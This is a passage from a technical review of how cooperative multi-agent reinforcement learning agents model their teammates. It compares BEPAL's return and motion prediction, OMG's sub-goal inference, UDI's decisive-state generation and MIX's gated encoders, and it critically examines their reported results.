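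Related research studies self-interested agents that account for how others learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, point out that existing methods of this kind often rely on assumptions about the others' learning rules that are frequently inconsistent. Lookahead largely avoids this problem because one program trains the whole team and can simulate the actual update rule. Because it relies on knowing that rule, it doesn't directly help with an unfamiliar partner whose learning rule is unknown.

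Forecasting further ahead lowered final scores when Chen and colleagues tried two and four rounds of trial updates on Ant 2×4 and HalfCheetah 2×3. They attribute the drop to the environment model, which is trained only on data from older policies, so its predictions get worse as the trial policies move away from them. On HalfCheetah, the extra rounds did seem to speed up learning early in training.

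## Predicting the return that teammates can expect

An ego agent can correctly predict its teammate's next move without knowing whether the move will help the team. Huang and colleagues' method, BEPAL (belief-based predictive auxiliary learning), trains each agent to predict every team member's future reward and where that member is heading. Each agent's critic already estimates future reward, so it is not obvious what a second estimate adds.

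### How BEPAL works

All the agents use the same network, but each keeps its own memory. At every step, the network represents an agent's observation as a small graph, with the agent at the centre and the objects it can see around it. A graph attention network learns how much weight to give each object and condenses the graph into a vector. The computation this takes depends on the number of visible objects, not the size of the map, and the approach works on a football pitch as well as on a grid.

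The agents also exchange messages. At each step, an agent chooses a movement and decides whether to broadcast its hidden state to its teammates, who receive it one step later. The receiver weights the incoming messages by relevance, adds the result to its encoded observation and passes the sum to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The LSTM's hidden state is the embedding zₜ. An auxiliary loss that makes this state more informative can therefore improve both the agent's own decisions and its messages. BEPAL's agents still need their teammates' messages after training, whereas LIAM's ego agent needs only its own history.

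Four parts of the network take the hidden state as input:

- The actor outputs probabilities for the movement and for broadcasting.
- The critic, a single linear layer, estimates the agent's own future reward.
- The return head, also a single linear layer, outputs N numbers, one for the future reward of each of the N agents.
- The motion head has two layers and predicts several features of every agent's movement. In predator-prey, these are positions and directions over the next several steps, and the head also predicts where the prey is.

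The training loss adds up their errors:

L = L_actor + βL_critic + μL_motion + νL_return

The return error is the squared difference between each agent's predicted and actual return, averaged over the N agents. The motion error is also a mean squared error. Huang and colleagues chose the weights by hand, using 0.05 for the critic (β), 0.05/N for motion (μ) and 0.5 for returns (ν). With five agents, the return error has 50 times the weight of the motion error, but the two errors are in different units, so this ratio is a poor measure of their relative importance.

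After training, the agents keep only the encoder, the message system and the actor. The extra heads raised training time from 68.7 to 74.0 seconds per epoch.

The discount factor is 1, so the return is the sum of all remaining rewards. Its meaning depends on the game. In predator-prey, each agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, so a return of −0.4 means a teammate will need eight more steps. In football, all the attackers receive the same reward of 1 for a goal. The N labels are then identical, and the best prediction is the probability that the attack will end in a goal.

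### Results in predator-prey and football

In this version of predator-prey, the prey doesn't move. Each predator sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, and the game ends when all of them have reached the prey. Huang and colleagues compared BEPAL with four methods in which agents also communicate. IC3Net's agents learn when to send messages, TarMAC's learn which incoming messages to attend to, and MAGIC uses a graph network to direct messages. BAMS, the method of *Multi-agent Cooperative Games Using Belief Map Assisted Training* (2024), trains agents to reconstruct a map of their surroundings. The table shows the average number of steps over five runs on maps without obstacles.

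| Map | Agents | Step limit | IC3Net | TarMAC | MAGIC | BAMS | BEPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 5 | 40 | 32.90 | 34.59 | 26.89 | 21.64 | 18.23 |
| 16 × 16 | 7 | 60 | 53.54 | 44.68 | 46.04 | 30.76 | 29.38 |
| 20 × 20 | 5 | 80 | 71.34 | 79.94 | 78.36 | 53.79 | 43.77 |

BAMS, the strongest baseline on all three maps, already has an auxiliary prediction task, so comparing BEPAL with it compares two kinds of auxiliary prediction. BEPAL's advantage over BAMS is uncertain. If the reported standard deviations describe the spread across the five runs, all three differences are less than twice their standard errors.

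With 10, 15 and 20 obstacles on the three maps, BEPAL needed 15.4%, 10.8% and 21.7% fewer steps than the best baseline. The mean is 16%, the same as the average improvement that Huang and colleagues report for the method as a whole, so their average seems to cover only the maps with obstacles. For the maps without obstacles, the mean is 13%.

In the football test, three attackers faced one defender and a goalkeeper. Each attacker could see only within a radius of 0.5 on a pitch 2 units long and 0.82 wide. BEPAL scored in 83.6% of attacks and learned faster than IC3Net, TarMAC and MAGIC. BAMS could not be included because it needs a grid.

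### Which prediction helps more?

Huang and colleagues also trained BEPAL without the return head, without the motion head and without either, which separates the effects of the two predictions. The predator-prey results come from the 12 × 12 map with five agents and ten obstacles.

| Predictions during training | Football success rate | Predator-prey steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.35% | 39.37 |
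| Returns only | 19.14% | 36.86 |
| Motion only | 72.97% | 24.52 |
| Both | 83.64% | 22.21 |

Motion prediction accounts for most of the improvement. In football, motion prediction raised the success rate by about 65 percentage points and return prediction by about 11. In predator-prey, motion prediction reduced the number of steps by about 15 and return prediction by about 2.4. Each had almost the same effect with or without the other, so return prediction does not appear to have duplicated what motion prediction provided.

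The smaller effect is less certain. The results include no measure of spread, and a reduction of 2.4 steps is about the size of BEPAL's standard deviation on the same map without obstacles. The comparison also starts from a very weak team. With neither prediction, the predators averaged 39.37 steps against a limit of 40, so they had hardly learned the task.

In predator-prey, the motion head must also predict the position of the prey, which is the main thing the agents are trying to find out, so its large effect does not come only from modelling teammates. Testing a version that predicted the teammates' motion but not the prey's position would show how much of the 15-step effect depends on modelling teammates.

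The later version of BEPAL, which Huang and colleagues presented at an AAAI symposium in 2026, has no return head. Its agents instead predict facts about the environment, such as players' positions and movements, obstacle locations and which areas the team has explored. With broadcast messages, they scored in 86.3% of football attacks and took 17.65 steps on the 12 × 12 map without obstacles. The earlier version, which had a return head, scored in 83.6% of attacks and took 18.23 steps. Huang and colleagues also replaced the graph encoder with a simpler one, so this isn't a controlled test, but return prediction is evidently not necessary for results at this level.

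They compared the newer version with TarMAC, where agents broadcast to everyone, and with MAGIC, where messages travel along a graph. BEPAL did better in all seven tasks with both forms of communication. In a robotic warehouse, where all the agents first imitated a scripted teacher, BEPAL then earned an average reward of 14.11 with broadcasting, against TarMAC's 0.04. With graph communication, BEPAL earned 13.27 and MAGIC earned 12.29.

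Huang and colleagues attribute the larger gains under broadcasting to more current information about the whole environment. This may be right, but TarMAC was also a weaker baseline than MAGIC in most tasks, which left BEPAL more room to improve on it.

### Do better predictions go with better performance?

In the 2025 experiments, prediction accuracy correlated positively with performance in both games, with an average correlation of 0.41 for motion prediction and 0.55 for return prediction. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that training on the predictions improves play.

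It is weak evidence for that conclusion, because agents usually get better at both predicting and playing as they train. In the 2026 version, each data point is a single training episode, so the amount of training differs between points. In football, the rank correlation between prediction error and success was −0.94, while the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was only −0.40. Steady improvement in both prediction and play could produce this pattern even if neither affected the other. Comparing runs after the same amount of training would be more informative.

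In predator-prey, a faster team can also appear to predict returns better simply because its returns span a smaller range. If a team needs 40 steps, its agents' returns lie between −2 and 0. If it needs 20, they lie between −1 and 0. A prediction that is off by a tenth of the range then has a squared error of 0.04 for the slower team and 0.01 for the faster one.

The ablation is better evidence because it measures how changing the prediction task affects performance. Return accuracy had the stronger correlation with performance, but removing return prediction reduced performance much less. Huang and colleagues explain this by the return head's overlap with the critic. A good critic improves the policy, and the return head tends to be accurate when the critic is, so the head's accuracy can track performance even if the head contributes little to it.

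### Critics, value decomposition and return heads

Three components of cooperative learning involve future reward, and they are easy to confuse.

| Component | What it outputs | Use during training | Use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Expected return of an agent or team | Judges whether actions turned out better than expected | None |
| Value decomposition | One term per agent, combined into an estimate of the team's return | Divides credit for the team's reward | Each agent chooses the action with its highest term |
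| Auxiliary return head | Expected return of one or more agents | Shapes the embedding | None |

The policy update uses the critic's estimate directly. If an agent's action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, training makes that action more likely. MADDPG gives every agent its own critic. COMA instead uses one central critic to estimate how much each agent's action contributed, according to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020).

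Value decomposition addresses the same credit problem in another way. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, approximate the team's value as a sum:

Q(h¹, …, hᴺ, a¹, …, aᴺ) ≈ Q₁(h¹, a¹) + … + Q_N(hᴺ, aᴺ)

Here hⁱ and aⁱ are agent i's history and action. Training compares only the sum of the agents' terms with the team's reward. After training, each agent picks the action that maximises its own term. In one task, two agents fetch objects, and the team earns 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. The learned terms largely separated the two agents' contributions, and each agent's term rose just before it made a delivery.

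But the terms don't have to be forecasts of anyone's return, because adding 100 to one agent's term and subtracting 100 from the other's leaves the sum and both agents' choices unchanged. Rashid and colleagues call such a term a utility, since by itself it does not estimate an expected return. Their method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a network in which raising one agent's term can never lower the team's value. QMIX still cannot exactly represent tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what its partner does at the same moment, as in the Climbing game. Agents don't estimate their teammates' terms in either method, so value decomposition is not a form of teammate prediction.

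An auxiliary return head predicts the return, but its predictions are not used to judge or choose actions. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear single-agent example. It uses separate networks for the policy and the critic, and adds a second value head to the policy network solely to give that network better features. Training alternates between improving the policy and training this extra head on the critic's targets, with a penalty in the second phase for changing the policy's action probabilities. The method needed less experience to learn than a well-tuned standard algorithm in nearly all of the benchmark's 16 video games.

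So predicting the same quantity twice can be useful. However, in that method the critic's errors never reach the policy network directly, so the extra head gives the network information it would otherwise lack. In BEPAL, the critic, actor and return head share one hidden state, which the critic's error already trains.

The return head's contribution to BEPAL therefore depends on the game. In predator-prey, the critic estimates only the agent's own remaining steps, while the return head also estimates the teammates'. In football, all teammates receive the same reward, so the return head and the critic estimate the same number. Removing the head still lowered the success rate by 11 points.

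One possible reason is that the return head is trained to predict the final outcome at every step of an attack. The critic learns from the next reward plus its own estimate for the following step, so information about a goal takes many updates to reach the start of the attack. Another possible reason is that the return error has ten times the weight of the critic's error. Testing a version with no return head and a more heavily weighted critic would help separate these explanations from any benefit of modelling teammates, but Huang and colleagues did not do this.

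Information that helps predict value can also be the wrong information for choosing actions. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. If the agent always judges correctly, its expected return depends on how many parts are left, not on whether the current part is defective. A representation that keeps only what is needed to predict this return therefore leaves out whether the part is defective, which the agent needs to know to make its decision. With this representation, the agent can do no better than reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode.

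Their experiments on single-agent video games gave mixed results. Performance improved when the actor and critic had separate features, even compared with a shared network that had four times as many parameters. But training the actor's features on value helped in algorithms that used large and varied batches of experience. An objective that arranged the actor's features by differences in value generally lowered scores, whereas predicting the environment's dynamics tended to raise them in the algorithms with large batches. These results roughly match BEPAL's ablation, in which predicting motion helped far more than predicting returns.

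### Limits of return as a target

The team's return depends on the ego agent as well as on its teammates. In the corridor example, a partner heading for station +3 produces a return of 7.29 if the ego agent always joins it. If the ego agent joins it only half the time and the return is otherwise zero, the average is about 3.65, although the partner's plan hasn't changed. A low return can therefore mean that the teammate has a poor plan or that the ego agent responds badly to a good one. Early in training, when agents rarely coordinate, most plans lead to low returns, so the label gives little information about which plan the teammate is following.

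In *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018) isolated part of the teammate's contribution by training a network on recorded games to predict each agent's return, with and without the teammate's state as an input. If the prediction is higher with the teammate's state, the teammate's current situation is better for the ego agent than the network predicts without that input. In a game where two agents can collect apples alone or capture a stag together, this difference was largest just before a capture. The researchers used it only to analyse behaviour, and the agents they trained to coordinate received predictions of their teammates' actions instead. The method measures the value of a teammate's state but does not identify the teammate's plan.

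Returns also change as the team learns. In predator-prey with obstacles, the slowest team member's return from the start of the game is −2 when the team uses all 40 steps, and about −1.1 once it needs only 22. The return head must adjust to changes in every agent's policy, including the ego agent's own, whereas the label for the prey's position means the same thing throughout training.

Single-agent research has treated outdated returns in different ways. *DNA* (2022) points out that when a policy changes quickly, training its features on value estimates from several earlier policies may conflict with the current policy's values. *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) deliberately uses past policies, with a separate head for each policy's values, so that no single output has to match several policies at once. Whether separate heads would help an agent follow changes in its teammates is an open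 question.

Sparse rewards cause a related problem. Echchahed and Castro note that predicting the immediate reward is most useful when rewards are frequent. Predicting the return is better suited to a game like football, because a single goal provides a label for every step that led to it. But a team that has never scored has a return of zero at every step, so the head can learn only to output zero. Motion labels are informative from the first episode, which may be another reason they helped BEPAL more.

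Finally, different plans can have the same return, like those for the two 10-point stations in the corridor, so predicting the return doesn't distinguish between them. Predicting a separate return for each agent doesn't solve this, because each agent's return can still match more than one plan.

An encoder trained on returns may still retain some information about who the other agent is. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the ego agent's opponent from return-trained embeddings with accuracy well above chance. However, they used a contrastive loss, and in one predator-prey test a squared error like BEPAL's produced noticeably lower rewards. Different opponents also tend to lead to different returns, so identifying them is easier than telling apart two plans with the same return.

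## Predicting a future state as the teammates' sub-goal

In the corridor example, the partner's cell three steps ahead distinguished all three plans, but its cell one or two steps ahead did not. OMG, the method in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference* (Yu, Jiang and Lu, 2024), chooses how far ahead to look using the ego agent's value estimates. It then uses the chosen future state as the teammates' sub-goal.

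### Why sub-goals might carry over to unfamiliar teammates

Yu and colleagues call action prediction short-sighted, and they argue that predicting several actions in a row is needlessly hard. In their example, an agent walks from (0, 0) to (2, 2) on a grid by moving up twice and right twice, which it can do in six different orders. An ego agent that predicts the actions has to tell apart six sequences that all lead to the same destination.

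Teammates with different habits may likewise take different routes and still stop at the same food item. An ego agent that has learned how to respond to a teammate heading for that item could reuse the response with a newcomer whose individual moves are unfamiliar. A newcomer may also pursue familiar sub-goals in a new order.

Yu and colleagues add a counting argument. Suppose a teammate chooses among n actions at each of k steps and every sequence leads to a different end point. The ego agent then has n(nᵏ − 1)/(n − 1) state-action pairs to learn. If only |G| of the end points count as sub-goals, there are at most k|G| pairs of a state and a sub-goal. With four actions, five steps and ten sub-goals, the agent has 1,364 pairs to learn if it predicts actions and at most 50 if it predicts sub-goals.

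In this example, using sub-goals reduces the number of combinations only if there are fewer than about 273 sub-goals. If all 1,024 end points counted as sub-goals, there would be 5,120 combinations, more than with actions. Yu and colleagues expect OMG to stay under the limit because it picks states with extreme values, which are rare, but they don't report how many different states it picks.

They also ran a small experiment on an 11 × 11 grid with two reward cells, where only the first agent to arrive earned the reward. They compared two learners, each paired with an agent that always headed for one of the two cells. One learner was given that agent's true next action, and the other was given its true destination. After 100,000 training steps, the learner with the destination had useful value estimates around both reward cells, while the learner with the action had them around only one.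 After 10 million steps, their estimates looked similar. So a correct sub-goal can speed up learning, at least when there are only two possible sub-goals and the learner doesn't have to infer which one is correct.

### How OMG infers a sub-goal

OMG first needs a compact way to describe states. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder e(g | s) turns a state s into a probability distribution over embeddings g, and the decoder d(s | g) tries to rebuild the state from an embedding drawn from that distribution. The loss is

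L_VAE = −log d(s | g) + KL(e(· | s) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first term is the reconstruction error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The KL term keeps the embeddings close to a standard normal distribution, so that similar states tend to get similar embeddings. Yu and colleagues train the VAE on states collected while preparing the other agents, then leave it fixed before the ego agent starts learning.

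During play, the ego agent can't observe a future state, so it has to infer the sub-goal from what has happened so far. It uses a second encoder, q(g | τₜ, sₜ), which takes the current state sₜ and the history τₜ of earlier states and everyone's earlier actions. Its output, the embedding ĝₜ, is the inferred sub-goal. This encoder is part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), whose encoder and decoder both receive extra information, in this case the history.

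Unlike LIAM, OMG therefore assumes that the ego agent can observe its teammates' actions during play.

After an episode, the program can look ahead in the record. For each step t, it picks one later state s*ₜ as the sub-goal and trains the CVAE with the loss

L_sub-goal = −log p(sₜ | ĝₜ, τₜ) + KL(q(· | τₜ, sₜ) ‖ e(· | s*ₜ))

where p is the CVAE's decoder. The first term rewards the decoder for rebuilding the current state, not the future one. The future state appears only in the second term, which pulls the inferred distribution towards the embedding that the fixed VAE gives to s*ₜ. Yu and colleagues describe this term as a safeguard against collapse of the inference model, but it is also the only part of the loss that teaches the encoder to predict. Their settings list a KL weight of 0.001, apparently for this term, so the pull may be fairly weak.

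The ego agent's action values Q(s, g, a) take the sub-goal as an extra input. They estimate the return from taking action a in state s when the teammates are heading for g. During play, the agent infers ĝₜ and usually chooses the action with the highest Q(sₜ, ĝₜ, a). In training, the target for Q(sₜ, gₜ, aₜ) is

rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, gₜ, a)

The same sub-goal gₜ appears on both sides because Yu and colleagues assume that the teammates are still heading for it one step later.

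Early in training, the inferred sub-goals are unreliable and could disrupt how Q is learned, so the program sometimes replaces ĝₜ with ḡₜ, the VAE's embedding of the state that the program later picked from the record. The probability of replacement, ε, starts at 0.5 and falls to zero, so by the end the policy learns from the same kind of input it will have after training. Yu and colleagues also built a version for PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, in which the policy receives the inferred sub-goal directly.

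### Choosing which future state counts

The program considers only the next H states, where H is called the horizon. It encodes each of them with the VAE and computes V(sₜ, g), the average of Q(sₜ, g, a) over the ego agent's actions. In a cooperative game, it picks the state with the highest value:

s*ₜ = argmax V(sₜ, g), with g drawn from e(· | s) and s in {sₜ₊₁, …, sₜ₊H}

In a general-sum game, where the agents' interests may conflict, the method replaces argmax with argmin and picks the state with the lowest value. The cooperative rule is optimistic because it assumes that the teammates were heading for the candidate state that is best for the ego agent, while the general-sum rule is conservative and prepares the ego agent for the worst one.

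According to Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, OMG blocks the policy's gradient at the encoder, as LIAM does. But reward still affects what the encoder learns, because the value estimates determine which future states serve as labels. This influence is indirect, as in SMPE².

### Experiments in 2024

Yu and colleagues tested OMG in three environments, with five training runs per method. They compared it with LIAM, with a simpler agent ("naive OM") that predicts the others' actions from its observations, and with the underlying learning algorithm without any model of other agents. In each environment, the ego agent trained with other agents drawn from ten fixed policies.

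In foraging, two agents collected three food items on an 8 × 8 grid. All the methods that modelled the other agent reached similar scores, but OMG finished its episodes in fewer steps. The gain is small in absolute terms, since the averages all lie between about 10 and 13 steps. Yu and colleagues attribute it to the OMG agent's ability to tell which item the other agent was after and avoid walking to the same one. The conservative rule worked better than the optimistic one, as they expected in a general-sum game.

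In predator-prey, the ego agent was one of three predators chasing a single prey. OMG scored clearly higher than both action-prediction methods, and PPO without a teammate model hardly improved during training. The optimistic rule did slightly better than the conservative one. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the game being cooperative, although their conference slides list the game under competitive scenarios. OMG treats the other two predators and the prey as one joint opponent, so the sub-goal it predicts for them is a state that results from the actions of agents working against each other.

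SMAC is the best test of the generalisation argument because it is fully cooperative and the ego agent met teammates it had not trained with. The ego agent controlled one unit in a battle. It trained with teammates from QMIX teams and was tested with teammates using 30 policies from QMIX, value decomposition networks and independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns separately. OMG with the optimistic rule beat all the baselines on all three maps. LIAM and naive OM also improved somewhat on IQL.

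Yu and colleagues also put a QMIX agent into the same mixed teams on the map with eight marines a side:

| The ego agent's seven teammates | QMIX's win rate | OMG's win rate (optimistic rule) |
|---|---|---|
| From different training runs | 21.6% | 70.5% |
| Six from the same team | 65.6% | 86.8% |
| All seven from the same team | 61.0% | 90.2% |

Most of this gap probably comes from the training partners. QMIX had trained only with its own team, while OMG had trained with ten sets of teammates. LIAM and naive OM are fairer comparisons because they had also trained with those ten sets. OMG's win rate also fell by about 20 points when the teammates came from different training runs, although the teammates' trouble working with one another may explain some of that drop.

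The appendix describes the SMAC results as averages over "100 episodes of fine-tuning". If the agents kept learning during those episodes, the results measure fast adaptation as well as generalisation. Yu and colleagues did not check whether different teammates shared sub-goals, so the results fit their explanation but do not test it directly.

Later results have been mixed. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues found that OMG performed well in foraging, but in one partially observable predator-prey setting it did worse than an agent that didn't model the others. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), training agents to predict the next observation helped only modestly with familiar teammates and didn't fix poor performance on new layouts.

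### What the ablations show

Yu and colleagues compared OMG's two rules for choosing the sub-goal in foraging with three alternatives, which were picking a random state from the next H, always picking the next state, and always picking the state three steps ahead. OMG's rules led to more effective training than any of these. A version that learned the chosen sub-goals by ordinary supervised learning also did worse than the CVAE. They suggest that the same history can lead to different sub-goals when there are several possible partners, and that the CVAE works better because it outputs a distribution.

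Yu and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps, and intermediate values worked best. With a horizon of 1, the sub-goal is always the next state, so predicting it is close to predicting the next action. With a horizon of 10, the program can skip important states on the way. The best value depends on the game, and they used 5 in foraging and predator-prey but 10 in SMAC.

Even with a horizon of 5, OMG often chose a state close to the current one. It usually predicts further ahead than action prediction does, but over 100 trajectories it picked the very next state 35.4% of the time, which is no further ahead than action prediction. It picked the state five steps ahead only 2.5% of the time, and the average was 2.3 steps.

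The clearest evidence that the choice of future state matters in cooperation comes from SMAC, where OMG with the conservative rule did no better than IQL, which had no teammate model. Both versions of OMG had the same networks and the same access to future states in training, so predicting a future state was not enough by itself to beat IQL.

However, the benefit could come from optimism rather than from predicting the teammates' intentions correctly. In the Climbing game, an agent that judged each action by its best possible result would choose A instead of drifting towards C. An optimistic sub-goal could have the same effect on the ego agent. Comparisons with random and fixed-step sub-goals would help separate these explanations, but Yu and colleagues ran them only in foraging.

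### Whose sub-goal is it?

The program selects the sub-goal only from states that actually followed, so the sub-goal is always a state the teammates reached. But the program ranks those states by the ego agent's expected return, without using the teammates' own rewards or values.

This can go wrong in the corridor. Ignoring the ego agent's own position, suppose a partner walks to station −3 through −1 and −2. The ego agent expects a return of 7.29 from meeting at −3 and 3.24 from meeting at −2. It expects about 5 if it knows only that the partner will pass −1, since the partner could still go on to either station. The optimistic rule correctly labels the walk with −3, but the conservative rule labels it with −2, which the partner only passed through.

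The optimistic rule fails with a partner that stops at −2. The candidates are then −1 and −2, and the rule picks −1 because its value is higher. Further training may compensate for this error, because if −1 becomes the usual label for partners that stop at −2, the ego agent can learn to respond to −1 as it should to those partners. The sub-goal would then usefully encode the partner's behaviour, though it still wouldn't be the partner's destination.

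In a real game, the state also includes the ego agent. If the ego agent picks up food on its own within the next five steps, the state with the highest value may be the one where it is about to do so. OMG then records the ego agent's success as its teammate's sub-goal. With a shared reward, this matters more when the two agents are doing separate jobs than when they are working towards the same event.

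Yu and colleagues measured how often the other agent reached the inferred sub-goals. They decoded each sub-goal back into a state, counted the different predicted states that the agent later reached, and divided by the number of states in the episode. This hit ratio rose during training but stayed below about 0.16. The ratio can't show whether OMG is good or bad at predicting destinations, because it counts each predicted state only once. An agent that correctly predicted the same final state throughout a 12-step episode, which has 13 states, would score 1/13, or about 0.08.

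### Predicting only the part that matters

A whole state also includes many details that no teammate intends. If a teammate is walking to an apple, the predicted state includes the position of every other agent and object when the teammate arrives. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute OMG's weak predator-prey results to its need to reconstruct the global state, which is harder when the ego agent sees only part of it.

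Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, call predicting the full future state "unnecessarily noisy". They divide the state into features that define a sub-goal, such as an agent's coordinates, and context that only constrains movement, such as walls. Their ego agent predicts a probability map of where the other agent will next collect food. The labels come from the other agent's rewards. When that agent collects an item, the item's cell becomes the sub-goal label for all the steps leading up to the collection. If the agent collects nothing more before the episode ends, the label is its final position.

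This removes the ego agent's values from the choice. It suits the competitive foraging game in Petran and Edelkamp's experiments, where each agent has its own reward. In a team with a strictly shared reward, the labels would require a separate record of what each agent collected.

Petran and Edelkamp compared this agent with one that had the same value network but no map of predicted destinations. After training, they blanked out the map to test whether the agent used it. The table shows the average advantage, in food items per game, on a game map with seven scattered items. "One-step" and "three-step" refer to how many real rewards the learner counted before relying on its own value estimate. Three-step learning was more stable.

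| Learning | View radius | Advantage with the map | Advantage with the map blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step | 2 cells | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Three-step | 5 cells | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| One-step | 2 cells | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| One-step | 5 cells | +1.50 | +0.84 |

(The one-step result with a radius of 2 leaves out a run in which the baseline collapsed.)

With three-step learning, the agent lost its whole advantage without the map of predictions, so it was apparently using them. With one-step learning, it kept much of its advantage, which suggests that the model had mainly made training more stable. Where food was dense, the predictions helped little whenever the baseline trained well, because an agent that lost one item soon found another. With three-step learning, they also gave almost no advantage against an opponent that followed the ego agent's movements to deny it food.

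Each setting had only three runs. Blanking out the map gives the network an input it was never trained on, which can itself hurt performance. The map also summarises past observations that the baseline didn't have, and Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that the stabilising effect may come from this history rather than from the sub-goals.

In a cooperative setting, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a similarly narrow target, predicting the partner's location and behaviour instead of the whole state.

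### UDI: showing a team's intention to people

People can look at a whole state, which gives it an advantage over an embedding or a return. *Unveiling Decision Intention for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces UDI, a method that makes a team's plans readable by generating a picture of an important state the team is heading for. UDI is meant to inform an observer, and Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't change how the agents cooperate.

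UDI selects future states by how much is at stake in them, using what Zhang and colleagues call the polarisation index. For a single agent with optimal action values Q, the index of a state is the return the agent would lose, on average, by choosing one random action there and acting optimally afterwards:

PI(s) = (1/|A|) Σₐ [maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here |A| is the number of available actions. If four actions all have a value of 10, the index is 0, because the choice doesn't matter. If one has a value of 10 and the other three have 0, the index is 7.5.

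For a team, UDI computes the index from each agent's own term in QMIX and takes the average. Zhang and colleagues are only partly right that this works because only the relative values of the actions matter. Adding 100 to all of an agent's terms leaves the index unchanged, but doubling them doubles the agent's contribution to the average. QMIX's mixing network can weight an agent's terms differently from one state to the next, so some states may get a high index partly because of the scale of the terms.

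The state with the highest index may be far in the future, where it is hard to predict and says little about what the team is doing now. UDI therefore gives less weight to distant states. At step t of an episode of length T, it picks the m that maximises

(1 − (m − 1)/T) · PI(sₜ₊ₘ)

In a 20-step episode, a state 11 steps ahead has half the weight of the next state, so it is chosen over the next state only if its index is more than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues call the chosen state the decisive state, s_D.

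A diffusion model then learns to generate the decisive state. In training, the program adds random noise to the true decisive state, and a network f has to recover the original. It receives the noisy state s̃, the noise level k and the embeddings z¹, …, zᴺ from all the agents' recurrent networks. The total loss is

L = L_RL + λ‖f(s̃, k, z¹, …, zᴺ) − s_D‖²

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training because early value estimates are too poor to identify decisive states. UDI displays an intention by starting with pure noise and removing it in 20 steps; using up to 300 steps made little difference. The network needs every agent's embedding, so UDI suits an observer with access to the whole team better than a single agent acting on its own observations.

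Zhang and colleagues first tested UDI in a grid game called Barrier Pass. Two agents have to reach food behind a wall, which comes down only while one of them stands on a floor switch of its own colour. One agent holds the wall down while the other goes through, and then they swap roles using a switch on the far side. The index was highest at the four states where an agent had to step on a switch or pass the lowered wall, even though the agents earn nothing for stepping on a switch. This is a good result for the index, because a method based only on rewards would have missed the switches. In the examples shown, the generated states matched these four states in order, and each stayed the same until the agents reached it.

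Zhang and colleagues tested UDI on six SMAC maps, with five runs each. They compared each generated state with the most similar state that actually occurred later, and measured how important that later state was. UDI did well on two maps with two or three agents, but worse with eight marines a side and with five marines against six. This is probably because identical units are easy to confuse, and because the state includes details, such as the time until a unit can attack again, that vary a lot but aren't critical to the task. Low or unstable win rates also hurt the results on some maps, because the index depends on accurate values.

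The accuracy measure is lenient because a prediction scores well if it resembles any later state, and two states of the same battle may share most of their features. Zhang and colleagues interpret the steady scores throughout training as a sign of stability. But if the scores were already good before the agents had learned to play well, the measure may just be easy to satisfy. A comparison with a method that copies the current state would help settle this.

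The polarisation index averages over the whole team, so it avoids OMG's reliance on one agent's expected return. But a state can be decisive without being a goal. If a team walks into an ambush and only one action can save it, the index is high in that state, even though no agent was trying to get ambushed. An observer shown that state could mistake it for the team's plan. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether seeing the generated states helped people predict the agents' behaviour.

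## Comparing actions, observations, future states and returns as targets

LIAM, BEPAL and OMG predict targets chosen before training. Their results are hard to compare because the experiments used different learning algorithms, environments and partners. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested four targets with the same learning algorithm, PPO. Their method, MIX, trains one encoder for each target and learns how much of each embedding to pass to the policy.

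### How MIX combines four encoders

At every step, four recurrent encoders take the ego agent's observation and previous action as input. Each encoder has its own memory, output embedding and decoder.

| Encoder | What its decoder predicts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The other agents' actions at this step | Squared error |
| Observations | The other agents' current observations | Squared error |
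| Future states | Every agent's observation n steps later | Squared error |
| Future rewards | The ego agent's own reward over the next H steps | InfoNCE |

For the first three targets, the loss is

Lₖ = E‖dᵏ(zᵏ) − yᵏ‖²

where zᵏ is the embedding from encoder k, dᵏ is its decoder, yᵏ is the true value of the target and E is the average over recorded steps.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tried values of n from 1 to 3, and used 2 in predator-prey and 1 in their other three games. The "future state" in MIX is therefore usually just the next state, so predicting it is closer to predicting the next action than to predicting a destination.

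A gating layer mixes the four embeddings into one, which the policy receives along with the observation. This design is a mixture of experts, with the encoders as the experts. The gate weights each feature separately. Suppose the first features of the four embeddings are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and −1.0, and their weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The first feature of the mixture is then 0.48, and the observation encoder contributes the most to it. The second feature can have different weights.

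The encoders learn only from their prediction errors because the policy's gradient is blocked, so reward can't add information that none of the four targets requires. The gate partly makes up for this by learning from reward which of the four embeddings matter.

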